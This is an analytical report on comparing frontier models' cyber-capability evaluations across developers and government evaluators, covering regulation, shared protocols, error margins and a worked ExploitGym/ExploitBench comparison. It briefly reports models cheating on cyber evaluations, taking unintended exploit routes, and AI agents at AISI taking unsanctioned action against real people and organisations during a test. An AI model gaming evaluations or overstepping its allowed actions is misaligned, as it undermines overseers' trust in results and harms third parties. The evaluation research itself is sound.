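The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but does not name any. Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to test rigorously, with elicitation that matches what people misusing the model could realistically do. They report their methods and results to the EU's AI Office, with random samples of inputs and outputs from the evaluations.

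Those samples would largely meet STREAM's criterion on example questions if they were public. Signatories need only publish a summary of the report they send to the AI Office, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The Office may therefore be able to compare developers' methods in much more detail than readers of their system cards can.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs, so a developer could comply without stating a token limit or a refusal rule. A developer may also redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five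 years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, which emphasizes published frameworks and summaries. The original rule would have been more useful for comparing developers, because an evaluator with access to the test records could have tested a second company's model under the first company's conditions.

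## Running one test on several developers' models

An outside evaluator can avoid many of the mismatches between system cards by testing several developers' models itself. In this common-protocol testing, every model gets the same tasks, scaffold, budget, grading, and rules for refusals and repeated attempts.

Collecting published scores in one table doesn't put the models through the same test, because each developer chose the conditions for its own scores. Each developer also chose which tests to publish, which can greatly affect the comparison. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On its own tests, CAISI found V4 closer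 to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Expert hacking tasks at AISI

AISI has run the same cyber tests on models from several companies. Its suite contains 95 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model finds a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a system. The tasks have four difficulty levels, and the advanced ones include reverse engineering, attacks on cryptography and unpacking disguised malware. For its report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI gave each model up to 50 million tokens per attempt and an average of five attempts per task.

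Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists AISI's later results for four models on the expert-level tasks.

| Model | Developer | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

The top two models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, scored too close together to rank. AISI puts the gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. All four percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 105 (75, 72, 55 and 51), as 21 tasks with five attempts each would produce. If AISI calculated them that way, GPT-5.5 succeeded on three more attempts than Mythos Preview.

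GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 23 points. On the same assumption, the margin of error for this lead is ±13 points if every attempt is independent and ±29 if all five attempts at a task always have the same result. Both models attempted the same tasks, which narrows the margin, so the lead is probably real.

Even a single evaluator's score for the same model can change between reports. AISI's April report gave Mythos Preview 73% on expert tasks, while its later report gave 68.6%. Fresh attempts or a revised set of tasks could explain the change. A reader who compared Mythos Preview's score from the first report with GPT-5.5's from the second would rank Mythos Preview higher.

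### Two completions or three

AISI also tests models on "The Last Ones", its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The network has four subnets and about 20 hosts. The model starts without any passwords and must reach a protected database. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts.

Digital Watch and The Decoder report that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives three of ten. The same post raises Mythos Preview's completions from three to six, which AISI attributes to a newer checkpoint supplied by Anthropic. AISI doesn't explain the change in GPT-5.5's figure. It may have run ten new attempts, received a different version of the model or scored one attempt differently.

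Chance is enough to explain the difference between two and three completions in ten attempts. If GPT-5.5 completes the attack 25% of the time, two sets of ten attempts would give different counts nearly four times out of five. Two completions in ten are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%, and three are compatible with a rate from 7% to 65%.

Ten attempts per model are enough to distinguish only models with very different completion rates. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a model with two completions in ten differs significantly from one with eight, but not from one with seven. AISI would need about 290 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 20% completion rate from a 30% one. Mythos Preview's rise from three completions to six could therefore be chance, since two equally capable versions would show a gap at least that large 37% of the time. A second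 simulation, Cooling Tower, which models an attack on an industrial control system, gives stronger evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved. No model had ever completed it before, and the newer checkpoint did so in three of ten attempts.

Later results include two Chinese models. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, together in July 2026 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table combines these results with the earlier ones, all obtained with a limit of 100 million tokens.

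| Model | Completions in ten attempts | Average steps reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 2, later 3 | About 22 |
| Strongest US models by July 2026 (unnamed) | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Not given | 11 |

The average number of steps is usually more informative than the number of completions, because an attempt that fails at step 30 adds more to the average than one that fails at step 5. Kimi K3's single completion is not quite significantly different from six, but its average of 17 steps is far below 28.5.

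### CAISI's tests of Chinese and American models

Most of CAISI's published evaluations have been of Chinese developers' models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025, and CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI includes the American models as reference points, but it tests them all under the same protocol, so readers can also compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's.

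CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two cyber tests. In ExploitBench, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test covers 41 vulnerabilities, and the model can earn up to 16 flags on each, for steps ranging from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code. The second test, CTF Archive Diamond, draws on 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

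| Model | ExploitBench | CTF Archive Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

The figures after the ± sign are standard errors, so the 95% margins are about twice as wide. On the capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview by 4.9 points, which is within the 95% margin of ±7.6. AISI also found GPT-5.5 slightly ahead on tasks of this type, again within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview leads by 16.5 points.

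The ExploitBench margins are probably too narrow. They match what CAISI would get by treating nearly 2,000 results (41 vulnerabilities, 16 flags each, three attempts) as independent. But flags for the same vulnerability are related, because a model that can't trigger the flaw will miss most of the other flags. If a model always captured either all 16 flags or none, the standard error for Mythos Preview would be 7.7 points instead of 1.1. The true figure lies between the two. Mythos Preview's lead is probably large enough to be real, but small differences on this test are less reliable than the margins imply.

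GLM-5.2's scores support this. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench at first and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment, published two weeks later. If the published margins are right, chance would produce a change that large only about one time in 20. Either the setup changed or the margins are too small.

CAISI limits each attempt at a capture-the-flag challenge to one million *weighted* tokens, which it calculates as:

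Weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is much larger than unique input because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. An attempt with 300,000 output tokens, one million unique input tokens and 20 million total input tokens comes to 930,000 weighted tokens, just under CAISI's limit of one million. That limit may therefore be much closer to AISI's 50 million than it looks, depending on how AISI counts tokens. Scores from the two evaluators aren't directly comparable.

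The evaluators' broader conclusions are easier to compare. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. The two institutes matched GLM-5.2 to different Claude models, but both put it several months behind the leading American models.

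### What a shared protocol leaves unequal

One scaffold can suit one developer's models better than another's, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. As a compromise, CAISI uses the same simple scaffold and token budget for agent tests, but it ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 with their developers' recommended settings, such as those for context length and sampling. For mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai; scores were 5–10% lower without it. A stricter protocol would have given every model a neutral prompt, but the scores might then have reflected how well each model worked with that prompt.

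Safeguards are harder to equalise. CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with outer safeguards such as classifiers switched off, but left every model's trained refusals in place. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI used to check safeguards. If Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 refused some tasks in the capability tests, leaving refusals in place would have lowered their scores but not GLM-5.2's. An evaluator can avoid this by testing helpful-only versions, but only if each developer agrees to supply one.

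The evaluator may also test something other than the released product. Mythos Preview's completions on The Last Ones rose from three to six under the same name, so the name alone doesn't identify the model behind either result. AISI tried to check OpenAI's updated safeguards for GPT-5.5 but couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received had a fault.

Open weights solve part of this problem, since anyone can test the exact model a developer released. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using a compressed version that Z.ai also appears to serve to its customers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup worked. But the two institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were available, and the model's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

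A common protocol also needs a rule for scoring cheating. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of rule changed the measurement more than tenfold. Applying the same rule to every model treats them equally, but scores will still be less certain for models that cheat often.

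Protocols can't stay fixed forever, either. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents at AISI took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations. Such changes are necessary, but if they restrict a model's tools or internet access, later scores may not be comparable with earlier ones. Protocols also have to change when models solve nearly all the tasks. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI is building harder simulations with active defences, and it will have to run older models on these simulations to compare them with newer models.

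### FrontierCyber and its moving targets

The security firm Irregular has a different solution to saturation. Its FrontierCyber suite gives a model current off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal, such as gaining control of a particular program. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or set a path to the goal, so the model may have to find a vulnerability that nobody knows about.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The gap is 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±8, so this test clearly separates the two models.

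| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on challenges labelled Hard than on those labelled Medium, and Sol did worst on Easy, excluding Elite. The labels are Irregular's predictions of difficulty, so a developer that reported only its model's success rate on Hard challenges could mislead readers about which challenges are difficult for its model.

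FrontierCyber can change over time because it uses real software. Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which Irregular is reporting to the affected products' maintainers. Once the maintainers fix them, later models will face a harder test. Irregular compared Astra and Sol on the same snapshot of the suite, and a comparison with any future model would also need to test every model on the same snapshot.

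Irregular's published comparison covers only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't yet show how Astra compares with Claude or Gemini. The firm is well placed to extend it, since it works closely with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Irregular also helped build AISI's advanced cyber tasks, so when the two agree about a model, some of that agreement may come from similar ideas about what to test.

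### Who pays and who controls publication

AISI and CAISI are government bodies that publish their own reports, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards. Some of their findings also reach the public first through a developer's system card. In the GPT-5.5 card, for example, OpenAI said of CAISI's biology testing only that it had found no broad increase in capabilities relative to GPT-5, according to thezvi. A reader can't use that statement to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude.

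Private evaluators often work for the companies they assess. Irregular tested Astra in partnership with OpenAI and thanks the company for the depth of the work, but does not state in its post who paid or whether OpenAI could have stopped publication. Readers need that information to judge whether a less flattering report would also have appeared, though the omission doesn't make the results wrong.

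The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote its AEF-1 standard to address such questions. SecureBio helped develop the standard and has published an account of how it meets each part.

| Part of AEF-1 | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for a version close to the one the developer will release and another without safety filters or safety training, and reports which versions it got |
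| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes charges companies for the cost of testing, discloses this, and never accepts payment that depends on the results |
| Independence of analysis | Chooses its own methods and controls its own public reports |
| Methods and results | Discloses the tests, scaffolds, tools and settings |
| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, and indicates whether this affects the conclusions |

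Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it considers disclosure appropriate, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary.

SecureBio goes beyond the standard to protect its tests. It keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it shares. It also puts marker text in its tests to detect leaks. Companies receive overall scores, not results for each task, and may not train on the questions. These rules are part of the reason SecureBio's own virology scores are better evidence of progress than scores from separate system cards. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing models task by task.

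AEF-1 makes an evaluator's work easier to trust, but it doesn't make two evaluations comparable. SecureBio could follow every rule and still receive a helpful-only model from one developer and a heavily safeguarded model from another.

Governments are working on common methods too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU and Japan. In July 2026, it set out best practices for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The document doesn't cover tests that use agent tasks, such as The Last Ones. NIST has started a programme of standardised evaluations on data that developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

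### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Developers could also run their tests on each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, using some of their own safety tests on each other's public models. The exercise covered alignment, meaning how the models behave, rather than dangerous capabilities, so it produced no scores on biological weapons or hacking to compare with those in system cards.

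It did show why such an exercise is hard to do fairly, since each company knew its own models better and had fuller access to them. A developer can examine its own model's hidden reasoning, try several checkpoints and train a version that doesn't refuse, while a rival normally gets only what the public interface provides. The developer has also spent months learning which prompts and tools suit its model. On a dangerous-capability test, these advantages would all raise its own model's score. Two companies could reduce the problem by exchanging helpful-only models, but each would then be giving a competitor its least protected system.

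Labs don't seem to have made a routine of running one another's tests, since Mowshowitz was still asking them to do so in April 2026. A reader commenting on thezvi objected that a test is more likely to leak into training data as more organisations handle it. An outside evaluator that keeps the answers to itself, as SecureBio does, avoids most of that risk, and companies don't have to give their tests to a competitor.

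### Placing models on one scale

No evaluator runs every test on every model. Statistical linking fills some of the gaps by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test from whatever results exist. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses overlapping benchmarks to place models on one scale in this way. CAISI does something similar with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It calculates the chance that a model solves a task as:

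p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at the task. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 27% if it is one unit lower, and 12% if it is two units lower. Epoch's index applies the same kind of logistic curve to a model's expected score on a whole benchmark.

The following invented results show how linking works.

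| Model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | Not run |
| B | Not run | 27% |
| C | 50% | 12% |

Models A and B are equally capable, although A scored 73% on test X and B scored 27% on test Y. They can be compared because model C took both tests, and its results show how much harder Y is. C scored 50% on X, which means that its ability equals X's difficulty, so both can be set at zero. Its 12% on Y puts Y's difficulty at 2. A's score places it one unit above X's difficulty, and B's places it one unit below Y's, so both have an ability of 1.

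The calculation would be impossible without C, because the formula would still predict 27% if five units were added to both Y's difficulty and B's ability. Only a shared test, a shared model, or a chain of shared tests and models can establish the two tests' relative difficulty.

The link also depends on the conditions under which C was tested. Suppose the evaluator who ran Y gave C too small a budget, and C would have scored 27% with a fair one. Y's true difficulty is then 1, not 2, and B's ability is zero, a full unit below A. The mistake in testing C made B look better than it is, even though B was tested correctly. This is why CAISI controls token budgets and scaffolds across the benchmarks it links. An index built from scores in system cards can't control them, so it may count a generous budget or a large number of attempts as extra ability.

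CAISI scores models' ability in points, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In its DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and DeepSeek V4 has 800, each with a margin of error of just under 30. If V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

Some scores in such tables are predictions. CAISI gives V4 32% on CTF Archive Diamond, but it ran only a sample of the challenges and estimated the score from the model's ability. This saves money and works well if the sample is typical. Estimating a model's overall ability from a single test is less reliable. The two institutes did this for Kimi K3's cyber ability, using only ExploitBench, and warn that its margin of error is wider than the other models'.

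The choice of tests also affects a model's position. Using all its benchmarks, CAISI places GLM-5.2 near GPT-5.2, which was released about six months before GLM-5.2. Using only cyber tests, it places GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6, which was released about four months before GLM-5.2. The cyber scale is better for comparing dangerous capabilities, because a general scale gives weight to school mathematics and science questions.

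Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own version of Epoch's index. A company's version can include private tests and unreleased models, which helps the company notice when its progress speeds up. But readers can't compare scores from different companies' versions unless the versions share enough tests or models to link their scales.

Giving each model a single number for ability also implies that the stronger of two models is more likely to solve every task. If Mythos Preview is better at building exploits and GPT-5.5 is better at capture-the-flag challenges, the formula would still give one of them a higher ability and treat the other's lead as chance. An average can also hide which stages a model fails to reach. Kimi K3 won 32% of the flags on ExploitBench but did not reach the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, for any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The strongest models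 UK AISI and CAISI tested reached that stage for an average of 20 vulnerabilities.

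## A worked comparison of two developers' results on exploit development

OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, two public tests of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra lists both companies' models in one table.

| Model | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% |
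| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | Blank |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% | Blank |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% |

Astra appears to lead the best Claude model by 12 points on ExploitGym and 30 on ExploitBench, but details in the footnotes make both leads harder to interpret. On ExploitGym, OpenAI tested Astra and Sol without the six-hour time limit, and the scores labelled Fable come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. Every score in the table is the highest achieved at any effort setting.

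The 30-point lead on ExploitBench is over Opus 5, but Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both tests. The useful comparison is therefore between Astra and Mythos 5.1.

### How each company ran the tests

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published two days before OpenAI's table, contains the ExploitBench results that OpenAI left blank. In the table below, OpenAI's conditions for ExploitGym come from the launch post and those for ExploitBench from the Astra card.

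| | Astra, ExploitGym | Mythos 5.1, ExploitGym | Astra, ExploitBench | Mythos 5.1, ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | All off | Production safeguards off | All off |
| Tasks | Not stated | 869 | 41 | 41 |
| Target's own defences | Not stated | Not stated | On | On |
| Scaffold | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI's infrastructure | The test authors' software |
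| Limit per attempt | No time limit | 2 or 6 hours | Not stated | 300 turns |
| Attempts per task | Not stated | Not stated | 5 | 5 in each of two modes |
| Scoring | Not stated | Mythos 5.1 judges its own exploits | Five attempts combined | Average per attempt, and three attempts combined |
| Score | 42.4% | 30.4%, from OpenAI's table | 100% | 11.80 of 16 flags on average; 222 full exploits in 410 attempts |
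| Margin beside the score | None | None | None | None |

### Tasks and scoring rules

In ExploitGym, the model gets a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw. It has to run its own code on the target and retrieve a hidden flag. An AI judge then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks, but Anthropic used 869. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of tasks, but its score of 42.4% can't come from one attempt at each of 869 tasks, because 368 successes round to 42.3% and 369 to 42.5%. A result of 381 successes out of 898 does round to 42.4%, so OpenAI may have run the full set, or it may have averaged several attempts.

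The 29 missing tasks make little difference to the comparison. Mythos 5.1's score of 30.4% on 869 tasks is 264 successes. If it had also tried the other 29, it would have scored between 29.4% (solving none of them) and 32.6% (solving all of them) on the full set, still well behind Astra.

Whether OpenAI applied the judge's check could make a much bigger difference. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, it captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them. OpenAI calls Astra's 42.4% a "success rate", which under the test's definition should include the judge's check, but the post doesn't describe that check. If OpenAI instead counted every captured flag, and Astra took unintended routes as often as GPT-5.5 did, Astra's success rate under the test's definition would be about 24%, below that of Mythos 5.1.

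Anthropic has the model judge itself, which would raise Mythos 5.1's score by only about one point at the error rate human experts found in an audit. In that audit, a Claude judge wrongly accepted two of 28 exploits that had used an unrelated flaw.

Both companies ran ExploitBench on the same 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, but they summarise the results differently. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) combines the flags that a model earns over three attempts, as does one of Anthropic's measures. OpenAI combines five attempts and gives full credit for a flaw if any attempt ends with the model running its own code. A model with a 30% chance of fully exploiting a flaw on each attempt would get full credit 66% of the time with three attempts and 83% with five.

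Anthropic's averages allow a rough conversion to OpenAI's rule. Five attempts combined can't earn fewer flags than the average single attempt, so Mythos 5.1 would score between 73.8% (11.80 out of 16) and 100%. In Anthropic's second mode, where the software tells the model to keep trying if it stops early, the average was 12.61 flags. That raises the minimum to 78.8%, slightly above Sol's 78.5%.

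Astra's perfect score is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Astra needed only one full exploit per flaw, so it could have scored 100% by succeeding in as few as 41 of 205 attempts, or 20%. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 54% of its attempts. It had ten attempts at each flaw, so it must have exploited at least 23 of the 41 flaws at least once, and it may have exploited all of them.

OpenAI left a Claude score blank, but LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a self-reported 78.0% for Fable 5, almost the same as Sol's score. The site has not verified the figure, which may belong to Mythos 5 instead.

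After this check, Astra still leads on ExploitGym if OpenAI applied the judge's rule. On ExploitBench, Astra exploited at least as many flaws as Mythos 5.1.

### Model versions and refusals

Both companies switched off their outer safeguards, but neither describes its model as helpful-only, so some trained refusals may remain. Neither gives a refusal rate for these tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that its ExploitBench results reflect access through Daybreak Blue, a restricted programme for defensive security work.

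Mythos 5.1 would have had to refuse more than 100 tasks it could have solved for refusals alone to explain the 12-point gap on ExploitGym. That seems unlikely, because Wang and colleagues counted 36 refusals from GPT-5.4 across 898 tasks, and it might have failed some of those 36 anyway. Astra's lead therefore holds up under this check too.

The lead applies only to the restricted versions, though. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cyber performance is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, which usually answers the requests that Fable's classifiers block. Fable's customers therefore don't get the performance reported by the 30.4% labelled "Fable 5.1". The public version of Astra also refuses to write exploits.

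### Time, attempts and scaffolds

OpenAI's table doesn't give the time limit for the Claude scores, but it was probably six hours. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour one. The two models are 6.4 points apart in the table, which fits the six-hour limit better.

OpenAI says that removing the time limit had little effect on Astra and Sol because they work quickly. Mythos 5.1 might gain more from extra time, because the earlier Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours. When Wang and colleagues included six-hour runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the number of tasks solved by at least one of the models they tested rose from 190 to 239, an increase of about 5.5% of the test's tasks. Opus 4.6 had almost stopped improving after 30 minutes, so nearly all of the increase must have come from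 Mythos Preview.

If Mythos 5.1 gained at the same rate each time its time limit doubled, it would need more than 60 hours per task to match Astra. This is only a rough estimate based on an older model, but it suggests that the time limit doesn't explain the whole gap.

The number of attempts could explain Astra's lead. Wang and colleagues allowed one attempt per task, and OpenAI doesn't say in its post how many it allowed on ExploitGym. On SRE-Bench, moving from one attempt to four raised OpenAI's scores by 11 to 13 points, about the size of that lead. But OpenAI clearly labels its four-attempt results on SRE-Bench, so it would probably have done the same for ExploitGym if it had allowed more than one attempt.

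Reporting the score from the highest-scoring effort setting matters less. If Astra were equally capable at six settings, picking the highest score would add at most about two points by chance.

Neither company names the scaffold it used for ExploitGym, so the scaffold's effect is harder to estimate there. Lee and Brumley measured the effect on ExploitBench by adding messages that encouraged models to continue. With these messages, GPT-5.5 gained some control over V8's memory on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16. The number of full exploits changed much less. Mythos Preview's count fell from 18 to 16, and GPT-5.5's stayed at zero, although GPT-5.5 produced one when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

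A difference in the target's defences would matter far more than any of this. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with standard protections, such as the random placement of programs in memory, switched off. When they repeated the successful tasks with protections on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The scores of 30% and 42% suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept the protections off, but neither developer states this alongside its score.

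On the current evidence, Astra probably leads on ExploitGym, provided that OpenAI used the judge's rule and did not count the best of several attempts.

### Error margins

Astra leads Mythos 5.1 by 12.0 points, with a margin of error of about ±4.5 if OpenAI ran 898 tasks and Anthropic 869, at one attempt per task. Subtracting 2.2 points for the missing tasks and two for the choice of effort setting leaves 7.8, which still exceeds the margin, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead.

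Sol scored 30.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 30.4%, so they effectively tied. Sol's 8.3-point lead over Opus 5 is larger than its margin of ±4.1, but ranking the companies by that lead would leave out Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's stronger model.

The declared risk levels are consistent with the scores, with Astra at Critical and Mythos 5.1 in the lower of Anthropic's two tiers. But the companies define their levels too differently for this consistency to add evidence.

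### The rebuilt ExploitBench

Astra's 100% score may partly reflect recall of known flaws. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra the description and patch for one flaw. Astra failed to exploit it, but recalled a different known flaw and used that to run its own code. ExploitBench gives full credit for this, but ExploitGym's judge should reject it.

Mythos 5.1 could have benefited from memory as well. Its training data runs to June 2026, and most of the flaws in ExploitBench date from 2024 onwards. Lee and Brumley also published the test's code in May 2026, along with transcripts from the publicly available models.

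To check for contamination, OpenAI built a new version of the test with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, but the drop doesn't measure contamination because the new test is also harder. It counts only full exploits, includes attacks on official Chrome releases, and may contain flaws that nobody can exploit under its rules.

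OpenAI has reported two scores for Sol on this test, 5.5% with the 300-turn limit and 11.5% with looser limits. In a later version of the launch post, OpenAI changed one of Claude's mathematics scores but left 5.5% in the table with the same footnote. The 11.5% is therefore a result under different conditions rather than a correction of the 5.5%.

Sol's 5.5% is the right score to compare with Astra's 39.0% if Astra had the same turn limit, which OpenAI implies but doesn't state. Sol's 11.5% is the better measure of what it can do. Astra's score is 33.5 points above the first figure and 27.5 above the second.

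All three scores match whole numbers out of 200 (78, 11 and 23), which fits ten attempts at each of 20 flaws. Even if every attempt at a given flaw had the same result, the margin of error on the smaller lead would be about ±26 points. Astra's improvement over Sol is therefore probably real and not just a product of memory.

OpenAI gives no Claude scores on the new version, so readers can't tell whether Astra is ahead of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could run a similar test, but it might have to leave out the June flaws because they may be in Mythos 5.1's training data.

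### Outside results for nearby models

No outside evaluator appears to have published results for both Astra and Mythos 5.1 on the same exploit test. In outside tests of the two developers' spring 2026 models, Anthropic's scored higher. When CAISI ran ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%.

ExploitGym also ranked Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5, with 157 successes to 120. Mythos Preview solved 66 tasks that GPT-5.5 didn't, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview didn't. The lead is 4.1 percentage points, ±2.1. However, Wang and colleagues obtained the Mythos Preview results in collaboration with Anthropic and gave that model an extra file of instructions. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, the hardest group of targets, with 22 successes to 12.

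Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. It argues that older, nearly saturated tests had hidden the difference. Epoch's cyber index draws on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so this is partly the same evidence again.

These results show that the order can reverse within months. They don't contradict Astra's lead in September, because OpenAI released two stronger models after that.

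The nearest outside check on the September models is Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which covers long attacks, not just single exploits. Astra's average success rate on the benchmark was 59%, and Irregular reports 27% for Sol. *It was in the system card*, a blog post by onyxdigital, gives 47.0% for Mythos 5 and 33.7% for Opus 5 on nine of the benchmark's challenges, figures that apparently come from Anthropic's own system card.

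If those nine were among the ten challenges that Astra attempted, Astra's average on them would be between 54% and 66%, still above Mythos 5's. But with only nine challenges, the margin of error on a single score could be as wide as ±33 points. Astra and Mythos 5 rank in the same order here as on ExploitGym, but Sol and Opus 5 do not, and the test is too small to establish the order of either pair.

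### What the published results support

At most, the evidence supports the claim that, in early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was probably better than Claude Mythos 5.1 at turning known flaws into working exploits when both ran without their outer safeguards. The claim is uncertain because it rests mainly on one row of OpenAI's table, and an undisclosed difference in judging or in the number of attempts could reverse it.

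OpenAI's best model, Astra, outscored Mythos 5.1 by a margin too large to dismiss as chance. Sol and Mythos 5.1 both scored about 30%, but Sol was OpenAI's previous model, so their similar scores don't show that the two companies' best models are level.

The results don't establish that Astra leads Anthropic's best model by 30 points on ExploitBench, or that OpenAI's models are generally better at writing exploits. They also don't show which developer leads now, because by November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. ExploitBench is unlikely to distinguish between these newer models, because the first Astra already had full marks. A new comparison would need ExploitGym scores for both, with the number of tasks and attempts and the judge's rule stated.
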